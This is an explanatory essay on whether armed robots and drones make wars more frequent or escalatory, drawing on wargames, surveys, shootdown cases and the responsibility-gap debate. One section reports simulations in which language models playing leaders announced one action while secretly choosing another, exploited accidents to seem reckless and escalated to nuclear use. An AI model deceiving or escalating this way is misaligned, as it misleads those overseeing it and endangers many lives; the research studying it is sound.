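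Now suppose the raid would kill 20 of the neighbour's civilians whether soldiers or robots carried it out. If the leaders ignore those deaths, having robots lets them order a raid that the fear of losing soldiers would have prevented, and 20 civilians die as a result. This is an example of moral hazard, which means taking bigger risks because someone else bears the consequences.

Leaders care about their own soldiers' lives partly because voters do. Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that military deaths can reduce public support for leaders who backed the operation. Robots remove much of that political risk. This probably matters most in democracies, since a government that accepts heavy losses anyway, as Russia's has in Ukraine, is less deterred by the risk to its soldiers.

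Iran may be an example of a state that sends aircraft across a border more readily when no pilot is at risk. It had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could fly reconnaissance missions but rarely sent them into Pakistani airspace. After it built up a drone fleet, its drones crossed the border several times in 2017, as Lin-Greenberg (2019) recounts in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a doctoral dissertation.

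In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects robots to make conflicts more frequent and less decisive. War is destructive, so two hostile states usually do better by making a deal. They fight when they disagree about who would win or who cares more about the dispute. Fighting helps to settle that disagreement, because a side that keeps going despite heavy losses shows how much it cares. With robots, states risk less by fighting, so more disputes become worth fighting over. But a side that loses only machines shows little about its determination, so the fighting settles less and tends to drag on. Gartzke also expects some weak states to give in without a fight to an opponent with robots, so some places would become more peaceful while force spreads to others. These predictions come from theory, and no war between robot armies has tested them.

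### Support for strikes with and without risk to soldiers

For the dissertation, Lin-Greenberg tested whether people support an attack more readily when a drone carries it out. He told 78 military officers at US Air Force colleges that a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the factory. One group read that the attack would use ground troops, another a crewed bomber, and a third a drone. In every version, the mission had a moderate chance of success and the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the American forces. The officers then had to advise their commander whether to launch.

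A separate sample of 1,609 American adults read about the same plan and said whether they approved of it. Lin-Greenberg told some that the mission was likely to succeed and others that it was unlikely to.

| Force used | Officers who would launch | Public approval, success likely | Public approval, success unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 63% | 77% | 40% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 61% | 20% |
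| Ground troops | 8% | 53% | 16% |

A third of the officers in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces when explaining their choice, while nobody in the other two groups did. Some officers opposed even the drone mission, for example because they doubted that a drone could destroy the factory.

Among the public, replacing ground troops with a drone raised approval of a mission by about 24 percentage points. Good prospects of success raised it more, by 37 to 41 points. More people approved of sending ground troops on a promising mission than a drone on an unpromising one. In a smaller survey of 303 adults, which asked whether the United States should launch the mission, the type of force made no significant difference.

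The results suggest that low risk makes military planners more willing to recommend a strike, and that voters are unlikely to stop them. But the officers' answers don't mean that robots would make wars eight times as likely. Each group had only about 26 officers, many people would consider the target justified, and politicians usually make the final decision.

Voters may react differently elsewhere. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. The dissertation also modelled two major powers confronting each other over a third country, and found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of winning, lowering the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits.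 None of these effects is certain, but if robots did improve the chances of winning, they would also strengthen the factor that mattered most to the American public.

### Seven wargames about a lost aircraft

If states use force more readily, the harm depends on what happens after the first incident. Lin-Greenberg suspected that governments find drones easier to lose, as well as easier to send, because nobody is aboard. A government that has lost only a machine should feel less anger and less need to retaliate.

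Lin-Greenberg tested this in 2017 with seven wargames and 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five people acted as American planners supporting Dakastan, a fictional ally in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three it was a crewed plane and all four Americans aboard had died. Everything else was identical, and he assigned the participants at random.

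All three crewed-aircraft teams proposed retaliatory strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Among the drone teams, one moved future flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed fighter escorts and threatened sanctions. The third sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level of American forces and planned another reconnaissance flight. The fourth planned a show of force.

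The participants' remarks help explain the difference. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and people joked about where to bury the survivors. In a crewed-aircraft game, an army colonel said "The gloves are off." But the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite another attack, and the crewed-aircraft teams tried to keep their strikes limited. One targeted a single missile site, and another targeted aircraft hangars, where it expected few casualties.

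With only seven games, luck could in principle explain the pattern. Suppose three of the teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they had lost. The chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft games is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg (2019) explains in *Game of Drones* that an ideal experiment would include hundreds of games, but even simple wargames are hard to run on that scale.

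A survey experiment with 158 US military officers makes chance a still less likely explanation. The officers read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so the difference did not depend entirely on deaths.

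The findings have limits besides the small sample. The participants were Americans with military backgrounds, not presidents or ministers who have to face voters. The crisis was invented and far from home, and no opposing team responded to their plans. A small country that lost a drone over its own capital might react differently.

The restraint can also encourage attacks on drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they didn't expect retaliation. Drones can therefore increase the number of incidents, because one side sends them more freely and the other attacks them more freely.

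### Shootdowns in real crises

Two incidents in 2015 allow a rough comparison of how a state responds to losing a drone and to losing a pilot. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The incidents involved the same countries and were only weeks apart, but a jet is worth more than a drone, and a second shootdown so soon after the first may have seemed more provocative. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which is much harder to do when a pilot has died.

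Two attacks on US aircraft allow a looser comparison. In 1969, North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation. In 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference".

In 2019, however, Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, according to an article on The Forge, an Australian defence website. The article argues that Iran had attacked the drone partly because it expected little reaction.

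The same article describes a case in which a drone led to a much larger clash. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Iran would probably not have risked a crewed aircraft, so having a drone may have made the incursion an easier decision, but it did not limit the fighting that followed.

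The Israeli case does not contradict the wargames, which tested how a country reacts to losing its own drone. Israel was reacting to a weapon sent against it, so the absence of a pilot gave a reason for restraint to Iran but not to Israel.

Lin-Greenberg concludes overall that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, as Vercesi (2026) reports in *The Remote Revolution*. The evidence fits this conclusion fairly well for uncrewed aircraft used mostly for surveillance, but armed ground robots differ from these aircraft in several ways.

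### From a lost drone to an armed robot

An army that loses a cheap ground vehicle has little reason to widen a war over it, so the finding about drones probably applies to ground robots in this respect. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken, though, if repeated losses reduce what the armed forces can do, and countries with small fleets would reach that point sooner. Robots guarding a border or a town would be obvious targets for repeated attacks.

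The finding applies less well once a robot shoots someone, because the Predator in the wargames was unarmed and flew over friendly territory. Suppose an armed robot at a checkpoint kills a family. Even if the robot's owner had no soldiers at risk, the family's country has dead citizens to avenge, much like the teams whose aircrew had died.

A state also has more to lose when its robots hold territory. If a reconnaissance drone crashes, the state can send another or do without the pictures. If attackers destroy the robots that hold a village, they may take the village, and the state then has to fight for it or give it up. That choice is not much easier when no soldiers have been killed or wounded.

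Robots may also deter attacks less effectively than soldiers. Troops stationed in a threatened country deter attackers partly because killing them would probably draw in the government that sent them. Sending robots signals less commitment because, as Gartzke argues, a government that risks only machines may not care enough to risk anything else. A militia could destroy the robots guarding a refugee camp and expect the government that sent them to do little more than protest.

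On the other hand, robots may be harder to drive out. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda soon after ten of its soldiers were killed, but losing ten robots would probably not have the same effect. Gartzke also warns that an enemy who can't persuade a government to leave by destroying its machines has a stronger reason to kill its civilians, or those of its allies. These could easily include the people the robots are supposed to protect.

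### Whether robots would make war cheap

The argument that robots lower the threshold for using force assumes that they greatly reduce what a state loses by fighting. So far they have mostly supplemented soldiers instead of replacing them. Ukraine has thousands of ground robots but still needs infantry to clear trenches and buildings. Long wars are expensive even for the side with better machines. If Gartzke is right that robots prolong fighting, they could reduce the losses in each battle but make the whole war more expensive.

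In 1991, the American-led coalition could bomb Iraq at little risk to itself, but as Gartzke points out, the bombing alone did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, and the coalition had to send in ground troops. A government that attacked a neighbour with robots might likewise have to send soldiers to achieve its aims.

This objection is less reassuring because leaders sometimes misjudge how much they will lose in a war. They decide whether to attack before they know how the war will go, so a mistaken belief that robots will keep losses low can be enough to start one. By the time they discover the real losses, withdrawing may be difficult.

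A defender's robots can also discourage attacks, since an invader would expect a harder fight. The RAND dissertation recommends that the United States invest in technology that improves its chances of winning and makes its forces cheaper to mobilise, because this would make its promises to defend others more believable. But the same machines can usually attack too, so a neighbour may not find them reassuring.

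In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two other RAND researchers include lower costs of aggression among the six, but conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders usually try to manage crises, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards. These are good reasons to doubt that cheap robots would lead the United States and China to war. They are less relevant to a raid on a weak neighbour without nuclear weapons, the kind of attack that would become most likely if robots lowered the threshold for using force.

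### How frequency and severity combine

Total harm equals the number of clashes times the average harm per clash, and that average depends heavily on rare clashes that grow into wars. The invented figures below assume that such a war kills 100,000 people.

| Forces used | Clashes a year | Deaths in an ordinary clash | Chance that a clash becomes a war | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
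| Soldiers | 10 | 100 | 1% | 11,000 |
| Robots, strong restraint | 30 | 40 | 0.25% | 8,700 |
| Robots, weak restraint | 30 | 40 | 0.5% | 16,200 |

In the first row, ordinary clashes kill 1,000 people a year, and the 10 per cent annual chance of a war adds 10,000 expected deaths. The two robot rows have the same number of clashes, and ordinary clashes are equally mild in both. They differ only in how often a clash gets out of control, which determines whether robots save about 2,300 lives a year or lead to about 5,200 more deaths. With three times as many clashes, the chance that each one escalates has to fall by roughly two thirds to keep total expected deaths the same.

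Actual war deaths are similarly lopsided. Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for most of the battle-related deaths in 2025. A technology that made dozens of border incidents milder but contributed to one more war of that size would increase total deaths.

Lin-Greenberg's research supports the expectation of more clashes and less retaliation, but it doesn't show how large either change would be. It also leaves out escalation that machines might cause by mistake. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would not increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war, and calls this assumption optimistic. Even if it held for each war, more wars of the same severity would kill more civilians.

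Total deaths could also fall while some people became less safe. If robots made great powers more restrained towards each other but more willing to raid weak countries, people in those weaker countries would face more attacks, and a worldwide guarantee of security would have to cover them too.

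## How automated forces could escalate a conflict by mistake

The people who decided how to respond to a lost drone had time to think. Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams had 30 minutes, and Trump cancelled the 2019 strike on Iran less than an hour before it was due. If armed robots on both sides are allowed to fire without human approval, they could exchange dozens of shots before either government heard about the first one. Nobody has documented a war that began this way, so the evidence comes from arguments about how such systems would interact, an analogy with the stock market, wargames, and tests of AI models.

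### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Imagine two countries, one north and one south of a river, whose armed robots patrol opposite banks.

Accidental escalation could begin when a robot from the northern side of a border loses satellite navigation and drives across a ford to the southern side. Its software still places it on northern soil, so it labels a southern patrol as intruders and shoots at them.

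Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that one side considers harmless and the other considers a threat. For example, the north might send 50 robots to the river to stop smugglers, and the south might mistake them for the first wave of an invasion and shell them.

Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses to intensify a conflict. For example, the southern government might order its robots to destroy a northern guard post, hoping to frighten the north into giving up a disputed island.

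Sacks (2023) defines accidental and inadvertent escalation this way in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. He warns that both become more likely if rival states have no clear framework for judging how their autonomous weapons will interact. Better testing might have stopped the stray robot, but would not have helped with the 50 robots at the river, because they worked as designed.

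Even supporters of military AI accept that it could escalate a conflict by mistake. A US government commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and expected autonomous weapons to bring military and humanitarian benefits. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's warning that unchecked global use of these weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability".

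### Replies faster than leaders can consult

A robot that detects a shot could locate the shooter and fire back within seconds. An officer nearby might need ten minutes to find out what happened, and the two governments might need hours to agree on the facts. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird argued that fighting at machine speed would leave leaders little time to exchange signals or consider diplomatic solutions.

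Speed can escalate a conflict even before anyone fires, because a government that expects to lose much of its force in a sudden attack has a reason to strike first, even if it would rather not fight. Laird's most worrying example is a future war in the Baltics, in which NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian radars and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO only wants to drive out an invading army, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of equipment. Moscow might conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still can.

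Robots that already face each other across a river can start shooting at once, but ground robots are too slow to invade suddenly. At 15 kilometres an hour, a column of Ukrainian vehicles would need four hours to advance 60 kilometres. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that even a lightning ground invasion would take days and an exchange of missiles would take several hours.

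### The flash crash

Scharre fears a "flash war", in which military systems escalate a conflict in a similar way to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes and then mostly recovered. The crash began in the market for e-minis, which are contracts on the future value of a US share index. Sellers outnumbered buyers, so the price plummeted, which frightened other traders into withdrawing and left even fewer buyers. Defense One (2015) explains that the trading programs interacted so quickly that they effectively determined their own course.

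The exchange's computers helped to end the crash by automatically halting e-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, share markets later introduced "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a single company's shares. The Center suggests something similar for military AI.

The analogy fails in several ways, some of which make war more dangerous. Scharre wrote in a Foreign Policy article republished by CNAS (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers. An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, but nobody has that power over two hostile armies. Deaths in war also cannot be reversed, while exchanges cancelled many of the most distorted trades afterwards.

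Other differences make a flash war less likely. Trading programs buy and sell all day, while a patrol robot may go months without firing. A falling price reaches every trader almost instantly, but a shot at one ford doesn't affect a robot 200 kilometres away unless someone has networked the robots. The flash crash is therefore a better warning about large, closely linked forces than about scattered patrols.

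### Secret rules that meet for the first time

Armies keep their robots' rules secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them. Two rival systems may therefore interact for the first time in a real crisis, whereas trading firms can see every day how their programs behave alongside those of other firms.

Suppose northern robots fire a warning shot at anything that comes within 100 metres of the river, and southern robots destroy the source of any gunfire. Each rule works well in its own country's exercises. Then a southern robot approaches the water, a northern robot fires a warning shot, and the southern robot destroys it. If the north has also programmed its force to answer the loss of a robot by shelling the nearest enemy post, people will die because nobody tested how the rules work together.

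A harmless version of this kind of escalation happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other set its price slightly below its rival's. The price rose above $23 million before a person corrected it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which states program "red lines" into millions of border drones, and each automatic counterattack crosses another red line. Leaders find it hard to stop the fighting without looking weak, and it eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario is presented as possible, with no estimate of its likelihood.

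Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a rival has built its robots for attack or defence, as Sacks points out. Existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air help little. According to Breaking Defense, some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

### Signals that machines miss

Armies often show restraint through their actions, such as pulling back or firing less. Laird warned that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat this restraint as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of determination for preparations to attack. If the south moved its robots back 500 metres to calm a dispute, the northern software might detect an undefended riverbank and send its own robots across.

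Engineers could program robots to hold back whenever an opponent withdraws, but an enemy could then fake a withdrawal to gain time. Soldiers can also be fooled, but they can work with vague orders, such as Scharre's example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. Recent AI models can interpret such an instruction much better than older software could. It is harder to know whether they would follow it reliably in a surprise attack, because there are few real examples to test them on.

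### An order or a fault

When a robot attacks, the victim's government has to work out whether anyone ordered it to. Suppose the northern government tells the south that its stray robot malfunctioned. That may be true, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. The north could prove its innocence by handing over the robot's software, but this would reveal its secret rules. Even the north's own engineers may be unable to explain the robot's decision, since the neural networks behind much of modern AI give little insight into how they reach their results.

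Doubt about whether an attack was deliberate can also help keep the peace. If nobody has died, both governments may find it convenient to blame a malfunction, much as Russia avoided a confrontation in 2015 by denying that the drone Turkey had shot down was its own. This becomes much harder when people have been killed and their families are demanding revenge.

### A small model of automatic replies

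The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. The first incident has size 1, which could stand for one shell, and each automatic reply is a fixed multiple of the one before. In the last column, both sides' robots must stop after the fifth reply until a person approves the next one, and people then choose smaller replies.

| Reply | Each 1.2 times the last | Each 0.8 times the last | 1.2 times, then a pause and 0.8 times |
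|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 2.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 10th | 6.2 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 38 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| All 20 added together | 224 | 4 | 19 |

If robots answer each attack with 1.2 times its force, the twentieth reply is about 38 times the size of the original incident, compared with about 1% of its size if they answer with 0.8 times the force. A small difference in how strongly robots reply therefore decides whether the incident escalates or dies out. If each reply takes three seconds, all 20 happen within a minute.

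The pause cuts the total from 224 to 19, but only because people use it to choose smaller replies. If they approved the same replies as the software, the exchange would still grow to 38 times its original size, but more slowly.

Restraint on one side is sometimes enough to stop a conflict from escalating. If the north answers each attack with one 1.2 times as large, and the south answers with one 0.8 times as large, attacks shrink by 4 per cent with every pair of replies. But if the north answers with attacks 1.5 times as large and the south's responses stay the same, attacks grow by 20 per cent with every pair.

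Real robots would also run out of ammunition. Four machine guns at a guard post can't fire 38 times as much as before, so the exchange of fire can keep growing only if the robots can call in artillery, missiles or other robots. Governments could limit the damage by not connecting border robots to heavier weapons.

A pause is also risky, because the enemy may destroy robots that are waiting for permission to fire. Scharre recalls that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. A commander who fears being slower than the enemy will want exceptions to the pause.

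A pause gives people a better chance of catching a false alarm when it lasts longer and they can check other sources. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the early-warning radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had far less chance to check what its system reported.

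### RAND's 2020 wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame that examined some of these mechanisms. The game was set in a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate at machine speed.

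In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much, but the fighting grew until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". This fits the earlier finding that losing a drone tends to produce restraint, since that restraint may last only until the first human death.

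Players also changed their machines' level of autonomy to show how determined they were. Giving robots more freedom to fire can make a threat more believable, because the attacker can no longer hope that the defender's leaders will lose their nerve. But the defender also gives up the chance to reconsider.

Sacks describes when such a threat could work, using the example of a country's naval blockade by autonomous vessels that attack any foreign craft that comes too close. The blockade is most stable if the vessels reliably do what the country says they will and the enemy understands this, because both sides then know which act will start the shooting. If the vessels are unpredictable and the enemy hasn't understood the warning, neither side knows what will happen. A border force of robots whose rules are secret would be closer to this dangerous case.

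RAND's game shows that experienced people can set up a force and then be surprised by what it does, even when they know the game is about AI. RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can't show how often machine speed would cause escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested AI directly by having language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

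Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which may explain part of the difference.

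Payne also built in accidents. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model received notice of the accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that these made them look more willing to take risks. A real government might be tempted to do the same after a robot malfunctions.

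A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), had calmer results. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each of the eight answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

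In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

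Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but in almost none of the benchmark's answers. One reason is that Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, which gave the models more chances to use them. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different set-ups, since Payne's models could lose to an opponent who fought back, while the benchmark asked for a single recommendation.

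AI models don't always escalate more than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared humans and AI acting as the US National Security Council in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The humans consistently tried to raise the stakes, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Results vary so much with the set-up that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for calibrating AI players and running carefully controlled games many times.

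These results matter more directly for governments that use language models as advisers than for armed robots. Language models playing presidents choose from written options, with no cameras, guns or real victims, while a border robot might run much simpler software that contains no information about nuclear crises. Models newer than those in both studies may also behave differently. For robots, the results are mainly a warning about testing, because a system that is restrained in one situation may not be restrained in another, and one good answer doesn't guarantee the same answer next time.

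### Why automation might calm a crisis

Better surveillance is probably the strongest reason to expect automation to prevent some escalation, and it does not require armed machines. Drones and image-recognition software can make it harder to prepare a surprise attack unnoticed, and can show a worried government that its neighbour's tanks are still in storage. An AI system could also help without controlling any weapons. Scharre suggests training one to make the best possible case that an alarm is false, so that officers with a few minutes to decide know what to check.

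Arkin's argument that robots feel no fear or anger applies to crises too, but a robot will hold its fire only if its owners have programmed it to and are willing to lose it. Software can also act rashly under time pressure without feeling any fear, as GPT-5.2's behaviour shows.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people escalate. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience took part in a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The crisis was the same for everyone, except that some players received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the others were told that these were unknown.

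Whether players knew their rival's AI capabilities made no significant difference to how forcefully they responded at first or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Both groups looked for diplomatic solutions and ways to slow the crisis down. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who didn't know its AI capabilities chose significantly stronger conventional attacks in reply than those who did.

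With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. CSIS had also scripted the rival's moves, so two automated forces could not provoke each other. The results are therefore some evidence that experienced officials stay careful when AI is involved, but they provide little evidence about what happens when machines act before officials can.

Armed forces also have their own good reasons to keep control of their robots. Robots that start unwanted fights waste ammunition, expose their positions and may drag their country into a war it could lose. Scharre says US officers strongly favour keeping people in control, partly because they distrust the technology. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

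For these reasons, a government is unlikely to knowingly let robots decide whether to go to war. It is more likely to let them return fire at a river crossing, where the decision seems small and it could lose the robots by waiting. If the enemy then jams their communications link, an order to stop may not reach them.

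## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a machine

Suppose a robot returning fire at a river crossing kills a fisherman. The response to his death affects the safety of everyone else who lives near such robots. If investigators find the cause, engineers can fix it before someone else dies. If officers and companies expect punishment or large bills, they have a reason to be careful. The fisherman's family may also get compensation and an explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, adds that identifying the culprit can help prevent revenge, because survivors then have less reason to blame a whole group.

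The threat of prison can't deter a robot, so deterrence has to work on the people who build, buy and send it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which no person is responsible for what a machine does. Any guarantee of security requires tracing and correcting errors and abuses, which will be harder if armed robots create such a gap.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

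| Kind of responsibility | What someone has to show | Who can bear it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person did wrong and could have known better | People | Condemnation, apology |
| Criminal guilt | A person committed a crime with the required state of mind | Mostly people | Prison or another punishment |
| Civil liability | Carelessness or a defective product caused the harm | People, companies, some public bodies | Compensation |
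| State responsibility | A state's conduct broke its international duties | States | Reparation, a promise to stop |

One kind of responsibility can exist without the others. A drug company may owe money to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even if it was right to sell the drug. Likewise, even if the claim that nobody would be responsible for a killing by a robot is true of criminal guilt, a state may still be responsible.

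### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thought that nobody could fairly face one here. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

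1. In a just war, someone must be responsible for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their families can't learn who killed them and why.
2. The programmers don't qualify. Unless they were careless, they aren't to blame for what a machine does after learning from its own experience, which they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander doesn't qualify, because orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
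4. The machine doesn't qualify, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow accepted that war involves accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. Sparrow compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The argument applies only to later machines that learn, form something like goals and choose targets for reasons. A gun turret that fires at whatever its software labels a rifle is probably closer to artillery.

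Sparrow compared the more advanced machines to child soldiers. Children can make choices that their commanders don't control, but they are too young to be blamed for those choices.

### Objections to each premise

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first premise, using the example of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and officials check their work. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, an engineer, an official or a driver is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because making every bridge that strong would waste money. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the tolerance level. They want governments to set one for armed robots, and think nobody would be to blame for the rare wrongful killings that even a properly built and used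 robot would commit.

They require that the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

The first condition stops an army from protecting its soldiers at civilians' expense. Simpson and Müller illustrate the problem with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Many people would find the second policy unfair even though it saves more lives. Robots that meet the condition avoid this unfairness because they reduce the risk to both soldiers and civilians, though not equally.

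The comparison assumes the war would happen anyway. If robots lead a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, civilians in the other country face more risk than they would have in peacetime. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it open. Their bridge also differs from a robot in that its users can often vote for the officials who oversee it, while the civilians a robot puts at risk usually live in another country.

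Several critics dispute the premise about the commander. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander can be blamed because he or she chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make a similar point about civil liability for AI systems in general. A person only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, so the machine's unpredictability is a known risk and does not excuse that person. Simpson and Müller also use the child soldier comparison against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they committed.

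Sparrow anticipated this reply, and thought it unfair to blame commanders for choices they couldn't control. He is partly right. A commander who accepts a small, well-tested risk of a wrongful killing deserves much less blame than one who orders a massacre. But the commander still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and is seriously at fault if it wasn't. Programmers also share responsibility for a robot's unexpected behavior if they let it keep learning among armed men and civilians, because they could have stopped it from learning once they had tested it.

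The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy, and that whether to punish them depends on why we punish people. That does little for the victims of today's robots. Sparrow pointed out that a machine capable of real suffering would count morally as a person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk.

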